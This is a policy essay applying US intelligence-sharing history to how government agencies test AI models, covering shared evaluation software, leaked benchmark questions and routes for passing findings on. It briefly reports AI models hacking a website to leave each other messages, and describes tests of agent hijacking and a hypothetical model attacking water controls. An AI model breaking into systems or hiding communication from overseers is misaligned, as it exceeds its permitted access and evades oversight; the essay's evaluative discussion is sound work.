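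The Defense Intelligence Agency commissioned a study a year after A-Space launched. By then more than 10,000 analysts had registered, according to *How A-Space is Shaping Analysts' Work* (Dixon, 2009). Dixon interviewed twenty users, who valued A-Space most for finding colleagues they hadn't known about. One question posted there drew 33 responses from 16 organisations. But analysts rarely used A-Space to write reports together or clear them with other offices, although it had functions for both. They still did their most important work in their own agencies' systems.

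A later survey found much less enthusiasm. *New Tools for Collaboration* (Treverton, 2016) reports that of 142 CIA respondents, 93 had never used A-Space, 23 had only browsed it, and 18 had contributed once or twice and stopped. That leaves at most eight regular contributors, while 140 of the 142 used the CIA's own messaging system every day. Some officers complained of expired passwords and clumsy software, but incentives seem to have mattered more. Managers promoted people for being the expert on a subject, and one CIA blogger who used the shared tools felt "practically unpromotable".

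Fingar's and Treverton's figures could both be right, since use may have fallen after the launch and the CIA may have been unusually reluctant. Treverton's sample was also not random. Still, a count of what named groups did is better evidence than a percentage of an unstated total. A coordinator who builds a shared platform for AI testing should count the tests that agencies run on it, because the number of registrations will overstate its use.

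A-Space also had to choose between admitting more users and letting them see more. Because only analysts could join, it was exempt from many of the rules that let an agency control who reads its reports. Concern about those exemptions delayed its opening to other staff by more than a year. When it opened to them in July 2013, as i-Space, users could post the controlled reports only in closed workspaces. AI testers will probably face the same choice. A developer might let ten named people, but not two hundred, read everything its unreleased model wrote during a test.

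The Library of National Intelligence, which Neary compared to a card catalogue, avoided part of this problem by showing analysts that a report existed and who had access to it, without automatically letting them open it. The same arrangement would suit test questions. An agency planning a virology test could learn that another agency already has 200 questions on the subject and ask to see some, without either agency posting the questions where more people could copy them.

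### Shared training and a list of experts

Sharing people proved harder than sharing documents. The DNI's staff failed to make the course Analysis 101 compulsory. Smaller agencies generally welcomed it, but Fingar writes that resistance in one of the largest "proved almost insurmountable". The course was meant to show analysts that their counterparts in other agencies were as rigorous as they were. Agencies had often built team spirit by disparaging the others.

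The DNI's office also revived a directory of analysts and their expertise. Earlier attempts had failed partly because such a directory could help foreign spies, and partly because analysts thought managers could use it to recruit or reassign them without asking. Fingar's office promised not to move people between agencies and let analysts describe their own expertise. It also gave them a reason to sign up, since only analysts in the directory could use A-Space.

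An inventory that lists AI testers by name will cause similar worries, especially in an agency with only one virologist. The coordinator could promise not to lend anyone without their consent, and could offer listed specialists access to shared computing. Each loan should have an end date and a record of which tests the person worked on. Without that record, the same biologist may judge a model's answers for two agencies, and a minister will hear that the agencies agree without knowing that both relied on one person's judgment.

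Joint training has a similar drawback, because testers with the same teacher tend to make the same mistakes. Agencies could teach record-keeping and the safe handling of models together, but leave each team to develop its own elicitation methods.

### The common computing programme

The most ambitious shared system was the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise (IC ITE), which went live in 2013. Until then, every agency had built its own desktop software. According to DVIDS's *Intel Officials Announce Community IT Enterprise Milestone*, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would build one desktop for all the agencies, and the five largest agencies would each provide some services to the rest. ODNI's *Chief Information Officer* lists the other services, including shared cloud computing and a common way to check users' identities.

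The intelligence agencies hoped to save money by pooling their computing, but they were slow to adopt the shared system. It was still at an early stage two years after its launch, so Congress required the five largest agencies to submit specific plans for adopting it (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). In 2016, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Intelligence Community* still raised questions about who owned the information in the shared cloud, and whether anyone had set up a way to measure the programme and respond to its users.

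In 2018 the DNI's office replaced the single desktop with common standards for services such as email and chat. Agencies could build whatever they liked as long as it met those standards. John Sherman, the office's chief information officer, said that one solution would not suit agencies with different security requirements and missions (Thoennes, 2018, *Striking a balance between compatibility and flexibility in the intelligence community*). His deputy, La'Naia Jones, pointed to the specialised tools that each agency used (Nextgov, 2018, *ICITE shifts to reference architecture*). The shared clouds and the application store remained, according to Trajectory Magazine's *IC ITE’s “Second Epoch”*.

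The shared clouds probably lasted because everyone needs much the same storage and computing power, whereas a desktop affects how each person works all day. AI testers could likewise share computers and a standard format for test records, but a team testing attacks on power networks will need different tools from a team judging laboratory advice.

Sherman acknowledged to C4ISRNET (2018) that IC ITE had also begun with top-secret systems, although many of the agencies' partners, such as the military and the police, worked at other classification levels. A shared AI facility would shut out most university biologists if it admitted only people with top-secret clearances, so it needs at least one room where biologists without that clearance can work.

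### Inspect, testbeds and the EU's support structures

AI testers already share some software. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source program for building and running evaluations. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them and with what tools, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Inspect can run a model's commands in a sealed-off environment, and it logs every attempt. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made tests, many of them from outside researchers. In early 2025 CAISI published an Inspect version of AgentDojo, a public test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent.

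American testbeds are harder to describe. A testbed is a controlled setting, with computers and sometimes physical equipment, for trying out AI systems. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Energy Department to develop testbeds and tools for finding out whether models could produce threats, including nuclear, biological and chemical ones. It also told NIST to help make testing environments available. President Trump rescinded that order. His administration's July 2025 AI plan also called for testbeds, but for piloting useful AI in fields such as farming, transport and health care.

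Outside researchers can apply to use the AI Testbed at the Energy Department's Argonne laboratory. It contains experimental AI chips, so it is mainly for testing hardware. A coordinator who finds "AI testbed" on an agency's list of facilities should ask what it tests and whether another agency could bring an unreleased model there next month. It is unclear whether another agency could do that at any American testbed.

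The EU's AI Act provides for shared testing by requiring the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". They are to test AI products for the authorities and develop new methods, and must give independent technical advice to the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and the board of member states' representatives. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty began. The article gives developers no right to commission work from these structures.

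The aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152*, is to strengthen member states' capacities. This could help small countries most, since a national authority with few technical staff can't keep a specialist for every kind of product. But 27 countries might send requests to the same few people. It is also unclear whether the Commission has designated any structure yet.

### DualChem and leaked questions

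The newest shared test in the United States is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026. It was the first product of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped decide what the test should cover.

DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Each could come from an honest chemist or from someone making a weapon. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale ran these questions on more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. With a model's help, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry raised their scores on such tasks from about 32% to about 48%. The models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The participants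 gave written answers, which don't show how many of them could have made anything in a laboratory.

Scale has kept the questions private. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale presents DualChem as a tool for government agencies, but it is unclear which agencies other than CAISSI may run it.

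Overfitting here means that a model has learned the test instead of the subject. Suppose a model can really answer a share $a$ of the questions, and a share $l$ of them, with their answers, leaked into its training data. If it remembers everything that leaked, it will score

$$l + (1-l)\,a$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $l = 0.3$, the score is 65%. An average model would look almost as capable as the best one on DualChem.

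A leak in a test of ability tends to cause false alarms, because a model can score well from memory. A leak in a test of safeguards tends to cause false reassurance, because a developer that has the questions can train its model to refuse those particular requests while it still answers similar ones. The developer may do this unintentionally, since companies gather training data from the web on a vast scale. Every agency that uses the test gets the same misleading result. Agencies also can't reliably compare new models with earlier ones, because nobody can tell how much of a rise from 50% to 65% is progress and how much is memory.

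Questions can leak without anyone publishing them. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the questions there and rely on a contract to stop the developer from keeping them. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark would have the same weakness if the agency ran it that way. Questions could also leak through a company's owners. In 2025 Meta, whose models the government wants to test, bought 49% of Scale, the company that holds the questions. There is no sign that Meta has seen them, but agencies should ask who at Scale has access to them.

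The answers to new test questions may already be published. OpenAI built MedChemBench, a drug-research test released in November 2026, from 117 papers and patents. It warned that models might already have seen them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026).

Public tests are still useful as a cheap first check. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions, to test one model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random will get about 102 right. Anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also train their models on the questions.

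One defence is to generate fresh questions for each test. *ChemArgus* (2026) mentions a science benchmark of roughly 18,000 questions that does this with some of its data. The method works well for calculations, where a computer can change the numbers, but less well for questions about laboratory judgement.

Another defence is to hold some questions back. The owners of a 600-question test could use 500 and keep 100 of similar difficulty in reserve. If a model scores 65% on the questions in regular use and 50% on the reserve, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points. Each use exposes the reserve questions, so they gradually become less useful too.

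### Shared software, separate tests

Agencies can get much of the saving without sharing tests. Suppose good test software costs 6 units to build and a set of tests costs 2. Three agencies that each build both spend 24. If they share the software but write their own tests, they spend $6 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. Sharing the tests too would reduce the cost to 8. Sharing only the software therefore gives them three-quarters of the possible saving and still leaves them with three different sets of tests.

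Separate tests also limit the damage from a leak. If three agencies write 200 questions each instead of sharing 600, a leak from one agency leaves the other two with sound tests. Each agency's score is less precise, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 questions and 4 with 600. The agencies can recover most of the lost precision by combining their scores if the questions are of similar difficulty.

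Shared software still carries some risk of shared error. If a faulty time limit cuts off every attempt after ten minutes, all three agencies will report that the model can't do long tasks. With open software like Inspect, many outsiders use the same code and may notice the fault. Agencies should test the software after every major update by running a model with known abilities through it. Each agency should also write its own solver, so that one team's weak elicitation doesn't affect the others.

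Sharing only the software saves less when the tests are the expensive part. If the software costs 2 units and the tests cost 6, three agencies would spend 24 working separately, 20 sharing only the software, and 8 sharing both. Biology may well be like this, because few people can write good questions and their time is expensive. Agencies might reasonably share one closely guarded set of biology questions and have different specialists judge the answers.

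## Moving findings between agencies

Suppose CAISSI finds that an unreleased model can sometimes get from a water company's office computers to the machines that control its pumps. CISA would have to warn the water companies. The NSA would want to know whether a hostile intelligence service could do the same thing, and the developer could strengthen the model's safeguards. The finding is useful only if it reaches these organizations in time, which may mean before the developer releases the model.

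Five barriers commonly hold up a finding like this.

| Barrier | What mostly removes it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Law and presidential rules | The official who classified the finding |
| Trade secrets and nondisclosure terms | Law, mainly through contracts | The developer and the agency that signs |
| Limits on giving regulators what a company volunteered | Law | Legislators, or the parties to the agreement |
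| Incompatible systems | Technology | Each agency's technical staff |
| Rewards for keeping information | Incentives | Managers and ministers |

Agencies tend to start with the fourth because they can buy a solution to it.

### Why findings get stuck

Governments classify information whose release could damage national security, and only people with the right clearance and a reason to see it may do so. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so even the fact that a model crossed it may be secret. CISA could then learn of a danger to water companies but be unable to explain it to them, because few of their staff have clearances.

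*The Domestic Intelligence Gap* (Burch, 2008) traces complaints about over-classification to a 1954 review of the intelligence agencies. Over-classification became a bigger problem in the 1990s, when the agencies had to inform scientists, financial experts and police officers who lacked clearances. Agencies also kept their raw data to themselves and shared only finished conclusions. If AI testers did the same, the recipient of a reassuring result could not check whether it was due to weak elicitation.

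Trade secrets are a separate obstacle, since an unreleased model's abilities, release date and early customers are worth money to a competitor. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, also makes the government's access to a model subject to requirements on confidentiality, nondisclosure and "use". A restriction on use might allow an agency to read a test result but not to use it for anything except advising the developer. These terms are much easier to negotiate before a test than after it, when the developer knows whether the result is embarrassing.

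A developer may also volunteer a model to testers on the understanding that the result won't lead to a fine. Congress gave companies a similar assurance in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which bars agencies, with limited exceptions, from using threat information submitted under it to regulate the companies' lawful activities. The law might cover a software flaw that a model found, but it would not cover a test of whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

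Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the reports to the aviation regulator. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The source of an AI finding would be harder to hide, because there are so few frontier developers that the regulator could probably guess which one was involved. In the European Union, the AI Office both tests and regulates, so developers have to assume from the start that the regulator will see everything.

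Incompatible systems can make findings harder to share. One agency's software can't open another's logs, or two agencies use different names for the same version of a model. A common file format and a single identifier for each version would fix both problems. Classified networks are harder to deal with. Staff can copy an unclassified file onto one fairly easily, but someone usually has to review anything that comes off it. Findings therefore move more easily from CAISI to the NSA than from the NSA to CAISI.

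The last barrier is that people often benefit from keeping quiet. Burch notes that a review in the late 1940s found the FBI reluctant even to attend meetings with the other agencies. Companies have similar reasons for silence. In May 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into a German website and used it to leave messages for one another. Irwin (2026) writes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the public learned of this in September from Reuters, which reported that company officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". It is unknown whether the company had told any government.

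Moving staff between agencies can change these incentives. A former NSA officer recalled knowing that things were improving when an NSA employee on loan to the CIA phoned to shout about the NSA's failure to share.

### Two hijackers the CIA had identified

The best-known American failure to pass on a finding involved nearly all of these barriers. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. While he was on his way there, it obtained a copy of his passport, which contained an American visa. An FBI employee working in the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message telling the FBI about the visa, but a CIA desk officer ordered that it not go out. Hours later, the same officer told other CIA offices that the FBI had the information, but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that it did.

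In March 2000 a CIA station reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had been at the same meeting, had flown to Los Angeles in January. The report was marked "Action Required: None", according to Congress's joint inquiry into the attacks. Nobody told the FBI or put either man on a watchlist. The two lived in San Diego under their own names, and Hazmi was listed in the phone book.

Mihdhar left the country in June 2000. In June 2001, CIA and FBI analysts showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and didn't mention it. An FBI analyst had relevant NSA reports but thought the rules prevented criminal investigators from seeing them. Mihdhar returned to the United States on 4 July.

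The government finally put Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist on 24 August 2001. FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar but labelled the request routine, which gave the office 30 days to act. The office assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. When an investigator on the *Cole* case offered to help, an FBI analyst refused, citing the "wall" of rules that separated intelligence from criminal work. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the analyst had misread the rules and that the NSA had already agreed to release its information. The two men helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77 on 11 September.

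A better database would have helped somewhat, but at several points someone had the crucial fact and did not pass it on. The law was a barrier mainly because people thought it was stricter than it was. Until late August, no one was responsible for finding these two men. The commission thought detaining them could have derailed the plot, though no one can know.

### The information sharing environment and the counterterrorism centre

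In IRTPA, Congress ordered the president to create an "information sharing environment" for information about terrorism. This was a set of common rules, technical standards and links between existing systems that would let federal agencies, states, cities and companies share what they knew. A programme manager in the DNI's office was to plan it and oversee progress.

In 2006 the GAO found that agencies were using 56 different labels for information that was sensitive but not classified. An official who received a document with another agency's label often couldn't tell who else was allowed to read it. AI testers will have the same problem if CAISI, the NSA and a developer each invent their own labels.

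The National Counterterrorism Center put analysts from several agencies in one building, with access to their home agencies' databases. It grew out of a smaller centre that opened in May 2003 under John Brennan. Brennan had to switch between half a dozen computers under his desk, but getting the CIA and the FBI to approve access to their databases was much harder. They agreed only when he threatened to take the matter to President Bush.

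The GAO put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2005 and took it off in February 2017. By then, the agencies had a plan, leaders committed to it and a way to measure progress. Those twelve years are good evidence that fixing such a system takes a long time, even with a law, a dedicated manager and strong public support. The removal is weaker evidence that the fix worked, because the GAO mostly judged how the effort was managed. An AI testing programme has fewer organisations to connect and could move faster, but a coordinator who promises that agencies will share findings freely within six months is probably wrong.

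### Christmas Day 2009

The new arrangements faced a serious test in 2009. In November, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria that his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported this to Washington but misspelled the son's name, so the State Department's search did not find his valid American visa. The counterterrorism centre added him to its main database, but he did not go on the list of people barred from flying. The NSA had also intercepted references to a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen that involved a Nigerian. On 25 December, Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, which failed to explode properly.

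In May 2010 the Senate's intelligence committee listed 14 points of failure. Only three or four mainly concern information that failed to reach someone. For example, the CIA did not distribute important reports until after the attack, and FBI analysts could not open some relevant ones. Most of the others concern people who had access but did not search properly, connect one report with another, or take the next step. The State Department could have revoked the attacker's visa, and the centre's watchlisting office could have looked for more evidence about him.

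Analysts at both the CIA and the counterterrorism centre could access much of the information, so the reforms had accomplished something. But the father's visit produced a database record that didn't require anyone to act, and nobody was clearly responsible for following up the warning far enough to either rule it out or stop Abdulmutallab.

The same failure could easily happen in AI testing. CAISI could upload the water company result to a shared site that 200 officials can read, and each of them could reasonably assume that someone at CISA was handling it. Suppose five offices receive a warning, and each independently has a 40% chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one acts is $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. If each office relies on the others and its own chance falls to 10%, the chance that at least one acts is only $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. A single office that knows it must reply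 would do better than these five even if it acted only half the time.

### The leaks of 2010

Wider access also makes large leaks easier, as became obvious within a year. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to a secret military network that carried far more than the job required, including a large database of State Department cables. Manning copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published many of them in 2010. The State Department responded by disconnecting its database from the network, so officials who had used it properly also lost access.

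In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to monitor their classified networks better and to set up programmes for detecting insiders who might leak. Monitoring can reveal that someone is downloading a quarter of a million documents, but it would be much less useful against a tester who remembers one alarming result and describes it to a journalist.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a finding, the chance that it leaks is 0.5% with five readers and 18% with 200. Giving access to another hundred people who don't have to act on the finding therefore raises the risk without making action more likely. Most of them only need to know that the finding exists and whom to ask about it.

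### The end of CAISSI's public reports

AI testing now has its own examples of findings that aren't shared. On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several unnamed people that the administration had told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. By November, ABC News was stating as fact that the reports had stopped. The halt is well established, but the claim that the administration ordered it rests on anonymous accounts, and the government has given no public reason for it. CAISSI still published guidance on AI incidents with CISA and the NSA in October, so the halt does not cover everything it writes.

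Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but it may wait a long time for an answer. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She set a deadline of 6 November, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention CAISI, so the requests may have been about other things. It is unknown whether the department met the deadline.

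Findings can still reach other agencies without public reports, and CAISSI may be sending the NSA more than before. But a public report reaches everyone at once, including state officials, hospital security staff and CISA employees without the right clearance, and nobody has to work out who is entitled to it. It also lets outside researchers find mistakes. The best argument for ending public reports is that a detailed report on a model's hacking ability would show criminals which model to use. That is a good reason to leave out details, but criminals would learn little from a short summary that they couldn't learn by trying the model after its release.

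### The unpublished testing framework

The rules for sharing findings are hard to obtain. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary testing framework on time. The framework was supposed to set out the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for government access to models (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A day later, three unnamed sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News looked into it in September, and more than two dozen groups from the left and the right had asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

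Little is known about the framework's contents, and most of it comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models, limits which government employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it. If this is accurate, the framework addresses the problem behind the leaks of 2010 but perhaps not the one behind the failure of 2009, because the logs would record who had access to a model but not who had to act on what the testers found.

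Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the framework on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The group complained that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies can release models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it refused to release any of the main documents, despite its September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

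The government had to list the records it refused to release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies that identify the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were apparently clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

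The government gave several reasons for withholding the framework, including national security and the 2015 cyber information law. The national security exemption covers only classified information. But in August, an official defending the decision not to publish had told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified, which suggests the framework was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only part of the framework may be classified. Under certain conditions, officials can also classify a document after someone has requested it. No court is known to have ruled on the government's reasons.

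The government withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because it had drawn the names from developers' confidential customer lists. Those lists are legitimate trade secrets, but they have little to do with the general rules for sharing findings, so the White House could publish the rules and keep the names private. At the very least, every agency that might receive a test result needs to read the nondisclosure terms, because otherwise a cautious official will assume, as the FBI analyst did in 2001, that the rules forbid sharing.

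### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most serious finding to move through the system so far came from developers' own tests. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

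The warning had already begun to spread. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cyber agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cyber security news site.

The same week, on 3 December, NIST said that it had assessed some recent research and remained confident in its standards. That research was four papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. The British agency told The Record that the papers were separate from the undisclosed discoveries, so NIST's statement was not reassurance about those weaknesses.

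Two other claims come only from press reports. The Financial Times reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies announced no pause in their statement, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. It is unclear when they first told the government, which agency received the warning and whether CAISSI was involved.

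From the outside, this finding seems to have been passed on well. The network operators learned what to do and how urgent it was without needing the dangerous mathematics. But it helped that the companies wanted to report the finding and that a replacement for the weak algorithms already existed. A warning is much harder to write when the only useful advice would reveal the danger, or when the developer would prefer nobody heard about it.

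### A procedure for passing on a finding

The following procedure would deal with most of these problems, and agencies could adopt it without a new law.

1. Before testing starts, the developer and the lead agency sign terms that list who may receive results and what they may do with them.
2. When the testers find something important, they write it up at three levels of secrecy within a day.
3. They send the appropriate version to a named person at the body that can act, along with a specific question and a deadline.
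4. That person replies with a planned action and its date, a refusal with reasons, or the name of someone else who has agreed to take over. "Noted" does not count as a reply.
5. If the deadline passes without a reply, the coordinator phones the person's superior the same day.

The terms with the developer need the most thought. They should give the developer a short time, perhaps two days, to point out trade secrets in a draft, but no veto over the finding. They should also make an exception for urgent danger, so that the testers can immediately warn whoever needs to know. Results that a developer volunteers might reach a regulator only as a summary, unless they reveal a serious danger or the developer has hidden something. A regulator with its own legal power to demand a model could still do so. Some developers will refuse terms like these, so the coordinator should find out whether a developer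 will accept them before committing two specialists to a test for three months.

Agencies can save time by running their checks simultaneously. Suppose classification review takes four days, legal review takes four, and the developer's review, under less strict terms, takes five. Done one after another, they take 13 days, so a finding made on day 15 of a 30-day test would go out on day 28. If all three started at once, it would go out on day 20.

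A single named recipient may be ill or make a bad decision, so each recipient needs a deputy. A second office can also receive a copy, as long as everyone knows who must reply. The coordinator can test the route by sending an invented finding, clearly labelled as a drill, and timing the response. A drill can reveal gaps, such as a cyber desk with no one on duty at weekends, before a real emergency.

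### One finding in three versions

Here is how the water company finding might look. The model, dates and results are invented. The first version is for cleared testers and a few named people at the developer:

> Model K, version 7, was tested without safeguards from 2 to 12 March. In 6 of 40 attempts, the model got from the office computers of practice network W to the pump controls. Five successes used weakness A and one used weakness B. The annexes describe both and contain every log. With its safeguards on, the model failed in all 40 attempts. Tester 1 thinks that more time would raise the success rate. Tester 2 thinks network W is easier than a real one because nobody was watching for intruders. The developer plans to release the model on 2 April.

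The second version goes to CISA and is sensitive but unclassified:

> An unreleased American model, tested without its safeguards, reached the pump controls of a practice water company in 6 of 40 attempts. The true rate on this network is probably between 6% and 30%. With its safeguards on, the model failed in all 40 attempts, but a success rate of up to about 7% would still fit that result. The testers disagree about how realistic the network was. Separating office computers from pump controls would have stopped all six attacks. CISA's head of water security should reply by noon on 16 March, saying whether and when CISA will warn water companies.

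The third is for the public, once the model is out:

> Before Model K's release, government testers found that it could sometimes attack the control systems of a practice water company when its safeguards were off. It did not succeed with the safeguards on, but the testers made only 40 attempts. The practice network may have been easier to attack than a real one. Water companies should keep their office computers separate from their control systems.

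The second version leaves out the developer's name and the two weaknesses because CISA doesn't need them to warn water companies. If either weakness exists in real software, the testers should tell the software's manufacturer separately.

All three versions include the testers' main doubts. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies published an unclassified version of their estimate on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the secret version's caveats and dissents, so the public read a more confident document than the president did. To check for the same problem, the testers can show only the public version to a colleague who wasn't involved, ask how dangerous the model seems, and revise the public version if the answer differs much from their own.

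## Did central control reduce disagreement among intelligence analysts?

The secret version of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded objections from three departments' intelligence offices, but its main conclusions were still wrong. Critics of the 2004 reform feared that a director above all the agencies would make such objections rarer. Appointing a coordinator for AI testing also risks making objections rarer.

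The critics wanted to protect analytic diversity, meaning real differences in method, evidence and judgement among bodies that assess the same question. To check whether the reform damaged it, we have to ask separately whether agencies began to differ less, record dissent less often, and make less accurate judgements.

These can move in different directions. If a rule requires a footnote for every objection, recorded dissent may rise even while analysts come to think more alike. Agencies may also agree more because they have better evidence. Suppose two agencies answer yes-or-no questions, each is right a share $a$ of the time, and their errors have correlation $r$. The share of questions on which they agree is

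$$1 - 2a(1-a)(1-r)$$

When two agencies start to agree more often, that alone doesn't show whether they have become more accurate or begun copying each other. If each answers the same yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of questions. If both improve to 90% accuracy and their errors stay independent, they agree on 82%. But they would also agree on 82% if they stayed at 70% accuracy and copied each other enough to raise the correlation between their errors, $r$, to about 0.57.

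### The dissents on Iraq

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) made the broadest objection. It thought the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme was not compelling.

An important piece of that evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department objected because its own centrifuge experts thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Air Force, which had expertise in unmanned aircraft, doubted that a small Iraqi drone was mainly meant for spreading chemical or biological agents.

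All three objections were right, so the agencies still held different views, and those views had produced better answers. They did not change the main judgement, partly because they concerned different parts of the case. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so only INR dissented on the larger question. The Army's experts on conventional weapons supported the CIA on the tubes, wrongly saying that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets. No agency dissented from the central judgements on chemical and biological weapons, for which they all relied on much the same thin reporting. The agencies also wrote the whole estimate in about three weeks.

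A warning can get lost in this way without anyone suppressing it. Zegart, in *Implementing Change*, takes an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. Nine analysts each watch one type of terrorist group in one region:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al-Qaeda | Worried | Worried | Not worried |
| Groups linked to Iran | Worried | Not worried | Worried |
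| Other groups | Worried | Not worried | Not worried |

A bureau chief reports concern to the agency's director if at least two of the bureau's three analysts are worried, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs report concern. The same views among the analysts can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on how the agency divides its bureaus. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for region A reports concern, so the director doesn't warn the president. If each bureau covers a type of group, two chiefs report concern and the director does.

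A coordinator of AI testing could lose a warning like this by asking each agency for a single verdict on a model. It is safer to collect every team's findings on every hazard before anyone summarises them.

### Posner's case against centralisation

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who co-wrote the article on intelligence failures with Luis Garicano, was the best-known critic of the reform. He argued against it in a 2004 review of the 9/11 Commission's report and a 2005 book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*.

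Evidence of a coming attack is usually ambiguous, so nobody knows in advance which interpretation is right. The argument is that separate agencies, with their own customers and habits, will tend to produce several interpretations. A single chief will set one list of priorities, and ambitious analysts will learn what the chief believes. Reports will also pass through more layers of management, each of which leaves something out. The president then sees fewer interpretations and gets them later.

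Garicano and Posner add that analysts might follow one another's judgments even without orders to agree, because an analyst who is wrong alone may lose a career, while one who is wrong along with everyone else loses little.

The reformers could reply that the Iraq failure happened under the old, looser system. The Director of Central Intelligence also ran the CIA, which firmly backed the centrifuge theory, and a director without an agency would have less reason to take sides. The 9/11 Commission did not want bland agreement either. Schmitt points out in *Truth to Power?* that it valued national estimates partly because they could "spotlight the areas of dispute".

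But Schmitt also doubts that independence makes an office objective. The CIA belonged to no department, yet during the Cold War much of its prestige came from correcting the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet forces. In the early 1980s Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union was behind international terrorism. According to Robert Gates, a later CIA director, analysts first set out to prove Haig wrong, and their early drafts left out well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups. A central office will probably come to favour certain conclusions too.

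### What the law and the standards required

Congress tried to combine central direction with disagreement among analysts. IRTPA required the DNI to ensure that agencies regularly checked one another's analysis and that policymakers were told about differences in judgement. It also called for a process for "alternative analysis", in which someone deliberately challenges the evidence and conclusions in a report.

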